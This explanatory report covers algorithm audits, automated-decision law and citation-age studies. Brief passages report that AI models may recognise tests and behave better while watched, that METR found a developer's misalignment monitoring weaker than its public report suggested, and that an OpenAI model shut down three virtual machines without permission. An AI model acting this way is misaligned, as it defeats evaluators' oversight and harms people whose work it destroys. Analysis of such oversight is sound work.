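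Sandvig and colleagues called for "regulation toward auditability". They wanted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to exempt audits in the public interest, and they wanted funding for a body to audit platforms routinely. Sandvig later challenged the act in court. The ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr* made it much safer for researchers to break a website's terms of service, though a company can still block their accounts.

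*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017), which called recommenders and search engines "algorithmic agents", compared platforms with banks. Banks are also opaque, but governments require them to disclose information and undergo stress tests and independent audits. Bodo and colleagues expected personalised media to lack such oversight for the foreseeable future. The DSA has since required the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, but the platforms choose and pay the auditors.

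An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. This matters most if the rules leave a lot to the auditor's judgement, because a company can then look for an auditor whose methods suit it. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they follow detailed accounting standards. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that no such standards existed for algorithms.

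### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

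The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups, which would give 0.4 in the earlier hiring example. The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has met the audit requirement, though it may still be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) identified further problems with the reliability of the data, the groups included and the required ratio. They work for an audit firm that sells a broader kind of test, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but they have also examined many of the published audits.

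The definition of a covered tool is a more basic weakness. The law applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. Under the city's 2023 rules, this means that the software's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other single factor, or overrules conclusions based on other factors. An employer that gives the score a weight of 30% and an interviewer's rating 35% therefore doesn't need an audit, even if the score often decides who gets the job. Applicants can't check these weights, so in practice employers decide whether the law applies to them.

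Few employers have published audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers some automated hiring software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders can't tell which of the other employers were breaking the law, because some didn't use such software and others may have used it in a way that fell outside the law's definition.

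The city's enforcement agency struggled with this too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". The agency had found one problem in a review of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A newsletter from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Applicants most need help in those cases, because they often don't know that software has screened them and so have no reason to complain.

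The city promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law firm WilmerHale reports in a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), that the agency has more money and staff, and expects it to enforce its laws more aggressively. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement could catch employers who ignore the law, but it wouldn't help applicants to employers who have legally avoided it.

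### Testing AI models from outside

Language models are in one sense easier to audit than hiring software, because anyone can question a public chatbot. But a researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may be breaking its terms of service, and the company can close the researcher's account. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that AI companies invite outsiders to report flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. It also proposed a standard report form and a shared system for passing reports on, since one flaw may affect several companies' products.

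They took much of this from software security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report weaknesses. The legal protection would serve much the same purpose as the exception that Sandvig and colleagues wanted. But the companies would grant it themselves and could narrow or withdraw it, which they could not do with an exception in law.

AI agents have made outside audits much cheaper to run. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 sock puppet accounts on X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. Sock puppets in older audits followed simple scripts, such as liking every post on a subject. In this study, a language model processed each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, look at the replies or ignore it, based on a description of the user it was simulating.

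Each of 14 invented people had 80 accounts, which the researchers divided at random into four conditions. One was a baseline, and the other three changed the age, gender or location that X could see. The instructions to the language model stayed the same, so the researchers could trace a difference in what X showed these accounts to the changed detail. Isolating one detail like this is nearly impossible with human volunteers, because an older user usually also behaves differently from a younger one.

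The accounts saw posts more than 200,000 times in total. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking promoted more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content. Changing a user's apparent age, gender or location made little difference on average, but the effects ran in opposite directions for different people. About twice as many of these individual effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance.

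If the language model plays a progressive or a conservative unrealistically, the error should largely cancel out in comparisons between accounts playing the same person, but it may still distort comparisons between progressives and conservatives. The results describe X in late 2024, and its ranking may have changed since.

This is a clear case of transfer, because Morosini and colleagues knowingly applied the sock puppet design and fixed one of its known weaknesses. But they still had only "black-box" access, meaning they could see the system's inputs and outputs but nothing in between.

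### What METR saw and the public didn't

A developer's internal records can change an auditor's conclusions. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

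METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

Sandvig and colleagues had discussed a similar arrangement for platforms, which the law professor Frank Pasquale proposed in 2010. Companies would disclose their algorithms to trusted experts, who would examine them without making them public. Sandvig and colleagues admired the idea but doubted it would work, since even experts couldn't predict a complex system's behaviour from its code. METR's review avoids some of that difficulty because the confidential material included evidence of how well Anthropic's monitoring worked.

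The review also shows that an auditor can receive a company's confidential material and still criticize the company publicly. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of examples they can't see. And a company that shares such material voluntarily can share less next time, which gives an auditor some reason to be tactful.

Internal access matters more if models can recognise a test. Résumé audits work because the employer doesn't know that the applicant is fictional. A language model may detect that a situation looks artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of recognising tests more often than its predecessor did. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Its engineers designed this deliberately, but a model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone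 intending it.

Road tests by outside researchers helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating in 2015. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to study what it does in real use, or to build tests from real tasks so that they are harder for the model to detect. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen and drive it, but the records of what a model does for its users belong mostly to the company and its customers. An auditor who can only send the model invented questions is therefore in a worse position than the researchers who tested the cars.

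### The auditors due by 31 December

The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also agreed to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed in September.

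In principle, this improves on what Sandvig and colleagues had in 2014, when researchers could expect platforms to oppose an audit. An auditor with a contract can ask for internal records and interview staff. Six of the most important AI companies will have such auditors at the same time, so it may become easier to see which of them gives its auditor the least access.

However, the accord leaves the two oldest weaknesses in place. Companies will hire their own auditors, as employers do in New York, and they can do so before anyone has settled what their controls must achieve, because the standards are due a month after the hiring. The accord is also voluntary, whereas the 1984 rule was binding on the airlines that owned booking systems, and it let outsiders ask for the ranking criteria.

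The new schemes have so far adopted the earlier remedies only where companies agree to them. Going further would be fairly easy. A government could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fee, so that no auditor depended on pleasing a particular client. It could also give auditors a legal right to the kind of evidence METR saw, and require them to disclose publicly when a company had refused a request. New York's experience suggests that it should also specify in writing which systems an audit must cover, in terms an outsider can check.

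## Automated decision law and the actions of AI agents

An audit can show that a system treats a group of people badly, but it doesn't correct the decision in any one person's case. A person whose bank refuses a loan, or whose welfare office demands money back, needs to know what part software played, why it produced that result and who can change it. European law mostly limits which decisions an organisation may leave to software, while American credit law lets lenders automate decisions but requires them to give reasons for refusals.

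### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The French law of 1978 barred judges from basing an assessment of anyone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile, a stricter rule than it set for public offices and firms. It also let people find out and dispute the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

The EU's 1995 directive covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, for example their work, creditworthiness or conduct. Article 22 of the GDPR applies more widely, because the processing no longer has to evaluate anyone. It has three elements:

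- An organisation makes a decision about an individual.
- It bases the decision solely on automated processing, which can include profiling.
- The decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of an online loan application does.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

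Organisations can try to avoid a law on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but courts haven't always accepted this. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four drivers who challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Checking for information and authority is a better test than checking whether a person was involved at all, though a reviewer with both can still miss the software's mistakes.

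### SCHUFA and the score behind the decision

Another way around Article 22 is to split the work between two companies. A German lender refused a woman a loan after getting information about her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and the general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

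The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the refusal counted, the woman could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score was calculated, but not from the agency, which did. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never object.

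The court didn't specify how strong the influence must be. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score clearly determines the outcome. It is much less clear whether it does when the lender looks at those applicants' bank statements and then refuses 60 of them.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what the affected person can find out about the decision. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that providing a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different personal data would have changed the result.

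### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal, and must either give the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

A scorecard doesn't produce reasons by itself, so regulators described ways to get them. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant got 10 points for time in their current job and 25 for existing debts, while people who only just passed averaged 30 and 40. The lender would give time in the job as the first reason, because the applicant fell 20 points short there, and existing debts as the second, because the gap was 15 points.

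An applicant who learns from the notice that the problem was a debt they never had can dispute the entry in their credit report. But the notice doesn't explain why the lender gave each factor the weight it did, much as MYCIN could display a rule but not the reason for it. The applicant also has no general right to have a person reconsider the application, a right that Article 22 would often provide.

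The method is harder to apply to a model in which factors interact. If existing debts matter only for people who have recently changed jobs, the size of each depends on which shortfall the lender calculates first. The lender can still produce a list of reasons, but another reasonable method might produce a different list.

### Citron's case for due process

Government decisions in the US come with stronger protections. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off a person's welfare payments. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems were defeating such protections, because people got no meaningful notice of why they had lost a benefit and officials at hearings deferred to the computer.

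Citron's second argument was that programmers can end up making the rules. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments on it. A programmer who translates the rule into code can change it without either step, and perhaps without realising it. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. Among other errors, the system applied income limits that the law didn't contain and so denied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to patients with breast or cervical cancer.

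Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind each step, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She argued that agencies should test their software, publish its code, and not automate policies that call for discretion. She also wanted courts to consider everyone a software error could affect when they weigh the cost of investigating it. A $50,000 examination of the software would be excessive if it only settled one person's $200 dispute, but if it uncovers an error that affects 10,000 people, it costs $5 per person.

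### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made the kind of error Citron had warned about, on a much larger scale. The welfare agency compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match, it told them to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If people didn't explain it, the system commonly divided their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

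Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the $13,000 total over all 26 fortnights, which assigns $500 to each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100 (a simplified version of the real test), the system calculates an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and demands $2,600 that the person does not owe.

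Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, explains why this was unlawful as well as wrong. The law depended on what people earned in each fortnight, and an average wasn't evidence of that. The scheme also made people disprove a debt that the government should have had to prove. Government departments already held data showing that many people on benefits didn't have steady incomes.

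Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, about A$2,200 per debt, and a further settlement in 2025 took the total cost to A$2.4 billion.

A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that before the scheme began, officials had received legal advice that averaging didn't fit the law, and that Cabinet had approved the scheme based on misleading information. The Commission recommended that agencies say in plain language when they use automation, give people a clear way to get a decision reviewed, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also wanted a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

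Australians could already appeal against individual debts, and some won. Carney, then a tribunal member, overturned several in 2017. The agency accepted these defeats without appealing to a court, so it could cancel one person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. According to *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025), the threat of legal liability finally stopped the scheme after tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had all failed to. The class action ended in a settlement, which created no binding law.

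Article 22 would have been of limited help, because the debts would have been just as false if an official had approved every letter using the same average, even though the scheme would have been less automated. Citron's remedies fit better. Anyone who compared the agency's calculation with the statute could have seen the mistake, and one examination would have covered every case.

### The chatbot and the hiring software

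Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, advocates and scholars. One of them called litigation about automated systems "retrofitting", meaning the adaptation of old laws to new circumstances. Two North American cases show how far old laws can be adapted.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares for travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot's answer was that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But according to the airline's own page, which the answer linked to, it gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal that heard the case took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

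In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, calling its suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one against the other. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it rejects a clear example of what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer. The tribunal needed no new law, because negligent misrepresentation already covered a company that carelessly gives a customer false information.

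The Workday case is harder because the employers were using another company's software. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

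In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. "Agent" here has its old legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf, and it refers to Workday, not its software. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet, because an employer who uses a spreadsheet to reject people still makes the choice. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

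The Workday judge and the EU court in SCHUFA applied quite different laws, but both refused to exempt a supplier from the law just because its customer formally made the final decision. This matters for AI agents, which usually depend on several companies.

### Article 22, Colorado and Australia in late 2026

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission also wanted an automated decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, an equally effective human alternative can weigh against the organisation. Turki reports that a study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the Uber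 deactivations and concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary even if its staff could have done the job.

National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, changed much of this. Their May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions but moved the point about human alternatives into a recital, an explanatory passage that can influence courts but isn't binding in the same way. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the move, calling this point the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Under the recital, an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

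Another part of the package affects whether people can get evidence. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests for personal data when the requests serve purposes other than data protection. Six Uber drivers used such requests to learn how its systems matched, priced and rated them, and an Amsterdam court ordered disclosure in 2023. The Council's narrower May draft would require an organisation to show that the person had an abusive intention.

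The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should settle its own in February, and the final negotiations can't begin until then. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

Colorado has gone further in retreating from its own law. In 2024 it passed what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the US, but it repealed and replaced that law in May 2026, before the main duties took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence", a return to the older label. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination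 and no longer requires developers and users of these systems to carry out impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mostly notice, record-keeping and human review. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what personal information the programs use.

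These laws differ in how much the software must contribute before they apply:

| Law | Software's share in the decision | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The sole basis, including a score on which someone else "draws strongly" | A prohibition with exceptions; usually human review |
| New York City's hiring law | The only factor, the largest factor, or one that can overrule the rest | Notice and a published bias audit |
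| Colorado's 2026 law | A material influence | Notice and human review |
| Australia's privacy duty | All of it, or a step substantially and directly related to it | A general statement in a privacy policy |

An employer that gives a hiring score slightly less weight than an interviewer's rating is not covered by New York's rule, and probably not by Article 22. In Colorado, the same employer would struggle to argue that the score had no material influence. Colorado has dropped some of the strongest duties, but its definition is harder to avoid.

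The Australian duty would have done little about Robodebt. Someone who received a false debt could have read that the agency used a program to identify overpayments, but not that the program averaged their income. Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected measures against harm to a whole class of people at once.

### One decision or 500 steps

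All of these laws assume that somebody can identify a decision. This was difficult even for a single letter in Pintarich, a 2018 Australian case. A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake, and a majority of the court held that it wasn't a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps without any official or employee thinking about them.

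Suppose a company tells an agent to fill a job. The agent reads 500 profiles on a professional network, rejects 480 of them, writes to the other 20 people and books interviews with the first five who reply. A manager then hires one of the five. The manager made the final decision, but the agent had already ruled out 480 people. SCHUFA's reasoning fits this case quite well, since the manager could choose only from the people the agent had booked for interviews.

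Unlike a person whose bank refuses a loan, these 480 people have no refusal to contest, because they never applied and don't know that anyone considered them. Interviewing whoever replies first is also a problem, because it favours people who can check their messages during the working day. No single message or calendar entry has a significant effect on anyone, but together they determine who gets an interview. A court could reasonably treat the whole run as one decision, and the company would then have to explain a process with hundreds of parts.

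The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A person who checks only the five candidates in the final result may not notice that the agent wrongly left out a sixth.

Automated decision law fits less well when an agent works for its own user. If a shopping agent books the wrong flight, nobody has judged the user, and the dispute is about whether the agent had authority to book and who should bear the cost. American contract law has partly covered this since 1999, when the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, now law in nearly every state, provided that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The booking therefore probably binds the user. The act also lets people undo some mistakes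 they make when dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, but not mistakes made by their own agent.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act, would add rules for consumer agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an agent would need documented, revocable authorisation of limited scope from the user, and would have to keep records of its actions. These rules would help settle whether a user had allowed a purchase, but it is less clear that they would expose a developer who had quietly set the agent to prefer shops that pay a commission.

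Legal scholars disagree about how much else needs to change. Maarten Herbosch, in an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, thinks liability law needs only targeted refinements, such as treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Christina Lee argues that the law of agency does not account for "shadow principals", the developers who keep influencing an agent after a user has started giving it instructions. The Air Canada case supports Herbosch's view, but it was an easy case because it involved one company, one false statement and a customer who had kept a screenshot. Lee's argument is stronger for agents that act for one party while another influences what they do.

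Neither Article 22 nor the consumer bill gives bystanders much protection. When OpenAI's model shut down three virtual machines without permission, it made no decision about the person whose work was on them. That person would have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence. Kolt's proposal to divide liability among the companies that build, run and use agents seems more useful to them than a right to human review. Review also comes too late for many of an agent's actions because, unlike a bank's loan decision, a sent email can't be undone. A human has to intervene before the agent takes such steps.

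Citron's audit trail carries over to agents better than most of the older remedies. A log can show which profiles an agent opened, what it had been told to look for and when it dropped each one. This is more reliable than the agent's own account of its reasons, since language models' explanations often omit what influenced their output. But the log doesn't explain why the agent dropped a particular person. One way to find out is to change a single fact and rerun the task, in line with the EU court's 2025 suggestion. An agent may behave differently each time, so one rerun proves little. But if it drops someone in 18 of 20 runs when the profile shows a two-year career break, and in 4 of 20 when it doesn't, the break very probably mattered. The candidate can't run this test, because only the company has the agent, its instructions and the other 499 profiles. A right to an explanation would therefore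 have to require the company to keep all three and run the test when someone asks.

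## Whether later researchers knew the earlier work

The fairness definitions of 2016 look like rediscoveries of work from the 1970s, while the researchers who audited X with simulated users knew whose method they were borrowing. A few cases can't show whether rediscovery or knowing reuse is more common. Several groups have counted references and co-authors across thousands of papers to measure how far back AI researchers cite and how much neighbouring communities cite and collaborate with one another.

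### The falling age of references

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) defined "citational amnesia" as "the tendency to not cite enough relevant good work from the past". They pointed out that nobody can measure this directly, because experts would have to judge what counts as enough, relevant and good. Instead, they measured the number of years between a paper and the papers it cites.

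Their data covered about 71,500 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with human language. The share of references that were at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014 and then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Reference lists also grew by about 42% over those seven years, so the falling share makes the forgetting look larger than it was. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited about six old papers, and a similar paper in 2021 would have cited about five among its 28 references. The share fell by more than 40%, but the number of old papers cited fell by only about a sixth.

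*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined whether NLP was unusual in the age of the work it cites, using about 300,000 papers in 15 fields from the preprint server arXiv. In four AI subfields, the mean age of references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. It hardly changed on average in four other areas of computer science, and it rose in several fields outside computing, such as particle physics.

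The starting figure of 12 years is high largely because of arXiv's general AI category, where the mean dropped from 17.6 to 12.2 years in one year while the number of papers halved. That probably reflects a change in which papers people posted there. In the other three AI subfields, the mean still fell substantially, from about 10.5 years to 6.6. Most of that drop came before 2020, and the means barely changed between 2020 and 2022 in three of the four subfields.

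The measured share of older references depends heavily on the data. Nguyen and Eger found that 3.4% of NLP references in 2022 were at least ten years old, about a fifth of the share Singh and colleagues found for 2021. The trend runs in the same direction in both studies.

### How growth lowers the average without any forgetting

Nguyen and Eger attributed the fall to the pace of AI research. Submissions to the main NLP conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so a researcher in 2022 had far more new papers to choose from.

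Suppose researchers in two fields pick their references at random from the past 20 years, so an old paper is as likely to be cited as a new one. The first field has always published 100 papers a year. The second published 100 a year for ten years and then 500 a year for the next ten. Every paper has 20 references.

| | Steady field | Growing field |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the past 10 years | 1,000 | 5,000 |
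| Papers from the 10 years before that | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean age of references | 10.5 years | 7.2 years |
| References more than 10 years old | 50% | 17% |
| Citations per earlier paper this year | 1 | 1.7 |

References in the growing field are about three years newer on average than those in the steady field, although nobody in the growing field prefers new work. Its old papers get more citations than the steady field's because more new papers are available to cite them. The average age of references can therefore fall while people read old work more than ever.

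However, growth at a constant rate over a long period leaves the average roughly unchanged. The average falls when growth speeds up, as it did in AI during the 2010s.

In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) doubted that growth was the main reason for citing less old work, since many fields are growing but differ in how much of it they cite. They compared NLP with 20 broad fields, from history to engineering, between 1980 and 2023. Citation of work more than ten years old had dropped from its peak by 12.8% in NLP, 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% in the average field.

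To adjust for growth, they divided the mean age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers. This reduced NLP's decline only from 12.8% to 10.4%, so they concluded that the preference for recent work was real. But this adjustment doesn't remove the effect of growth. In the table above, growth explains the whole difference between the two fields, so a good adjustment would reduce the 32% gap to zero. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of papers per year widens it to about 49%.

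Their comparison over time is more useful. In the 2000s, NLP published more papers each year while its references got older, so growth doesn't always lower the average age of references. But old papers were also becoming easier to find online, which may have hidden the effect of growth. A better test would calculate, for each field and year, the average age expected if references were chosen at random, and compare it with the actual average. Nguyen and Eger suggested a statistical model of this kind as future work.

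### Other influences on a reference list

Industry funding seems to make little difference to the age of the work that AI papers cite. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. For 2018 to 2022, references averaged 4.79 years old in industry-funded papers and 5.03 years old in papers with no funding, a difference of about three months.

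Peer review gives authors a reason to leave out old papers they know. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that reviewers rated experimental work as less novel in papers with older references and more novel in papers with many recent ones. This is a correlation, and it may arise because papers on fashionable topics both seem newer and have newer work to cite. But an author who believes reviewers judge novelty by the age of the references might well replace a reference from 1983 with one from last year.

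*Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared references chosen by language models with those chosen by people. The models tended to cite older papers, especially when contrasting a paper with earlier work. In those cases, the gap was 1.6 to 3.1 years for the four models with a statistically significant difference. If researchers let a model suggest their references, the average age of those references could rise even if the researchers read no more old work than before.

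For algorithmic accountability, the bigger problem with all these averages is the long gap between the earlier and later work. Nancy Cole defined what became "equality of opportunity" 43 years before computer scientists did. A count of references more than ten years old does not distinguish Cole's article from a paper published in 2006. An average is also poor at detecting a single important reference. If a paper has 39 references with a mean age of four years, adding one that is 50 years old raises the mean only to about 5.2 years, well within the normal range.

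Much of the earlier work also came from outside computer science. Wahle and colleagues found that the mathematics and linguistics work cited in NLP papers was about 13 years old on average, compared with about four for engineering. Researchers may read little old work in their own field but look further back in some others. The study didn't report on educational testing or the psychology of control rooms, where many of the accountability findings came from.

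### Two literatures on the same task

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) came closer to addressing whether people know earlier work on their own problem. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers in translation and summarisation had long used evaluation metrics to score a finished system's output. Both take a piece of text and return a number that should match human judgement.

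For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers on reward models and up to 300 on metrics, and sorted the papers they cited by words in the title or abstract. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one subject to the other, while almost 40% of citations in reward-model papers were to work on reward models or reinforcement learning. In 2025, references were 3.6 years old on average in reward-model papers and 5.0 years old in papers on metrics.

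The word search counted a cited paper as work on metrics only if it used the word "metric", so it would have missed one that used only the term "evaluation method". Gehrmann advised caution about the exact numbers. Some of the missing citations weren't due to ignorance. An influential 2020 study of reward models for summarisation compared its data on human preferences with ROUGE, a metric from 2004, so the researchers knew at least part of the older literature, but they didn't use the better metrics that had appeared since.

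Gehrmann also tested whether the older work would have helped. The researchers who built a test for reward models had concluded that hard translations needed "more sophisticated mechanisms", but they hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on the same test, in which a model has to pick the translation that people rated higher. For translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the better of two much larger language models. For English into German, it did about as well as they did. For translations into English, however, it scored only 59%, while the best language model scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese.

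This shows that the test's creators missed a strong competitor, but not that older metrics are better in general. It is a useful way to study rediscovery because, unlike citation counts, it separates whether researchers cited the earlier work from whether that work would have solved their problem.

### Safety and ethics research

Other studies examine the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found 6,442 papers in the two fields from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped their co-authorship. Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one community.

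Roytburg and Miller reported that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with people in their own area. These rates are consistent with the overall figure of 83.1% only if that figure excludes every collaboration with a "mixed" author, someone whose papers matched keywords from both areas. Mixed authors made up 51% of the people in the network, so the overall figure covers less than half of them.

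Another of their results suggests a smaller gap. They counted how many pairs of researchers were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. This was true of 23.6% of pairs within safety, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

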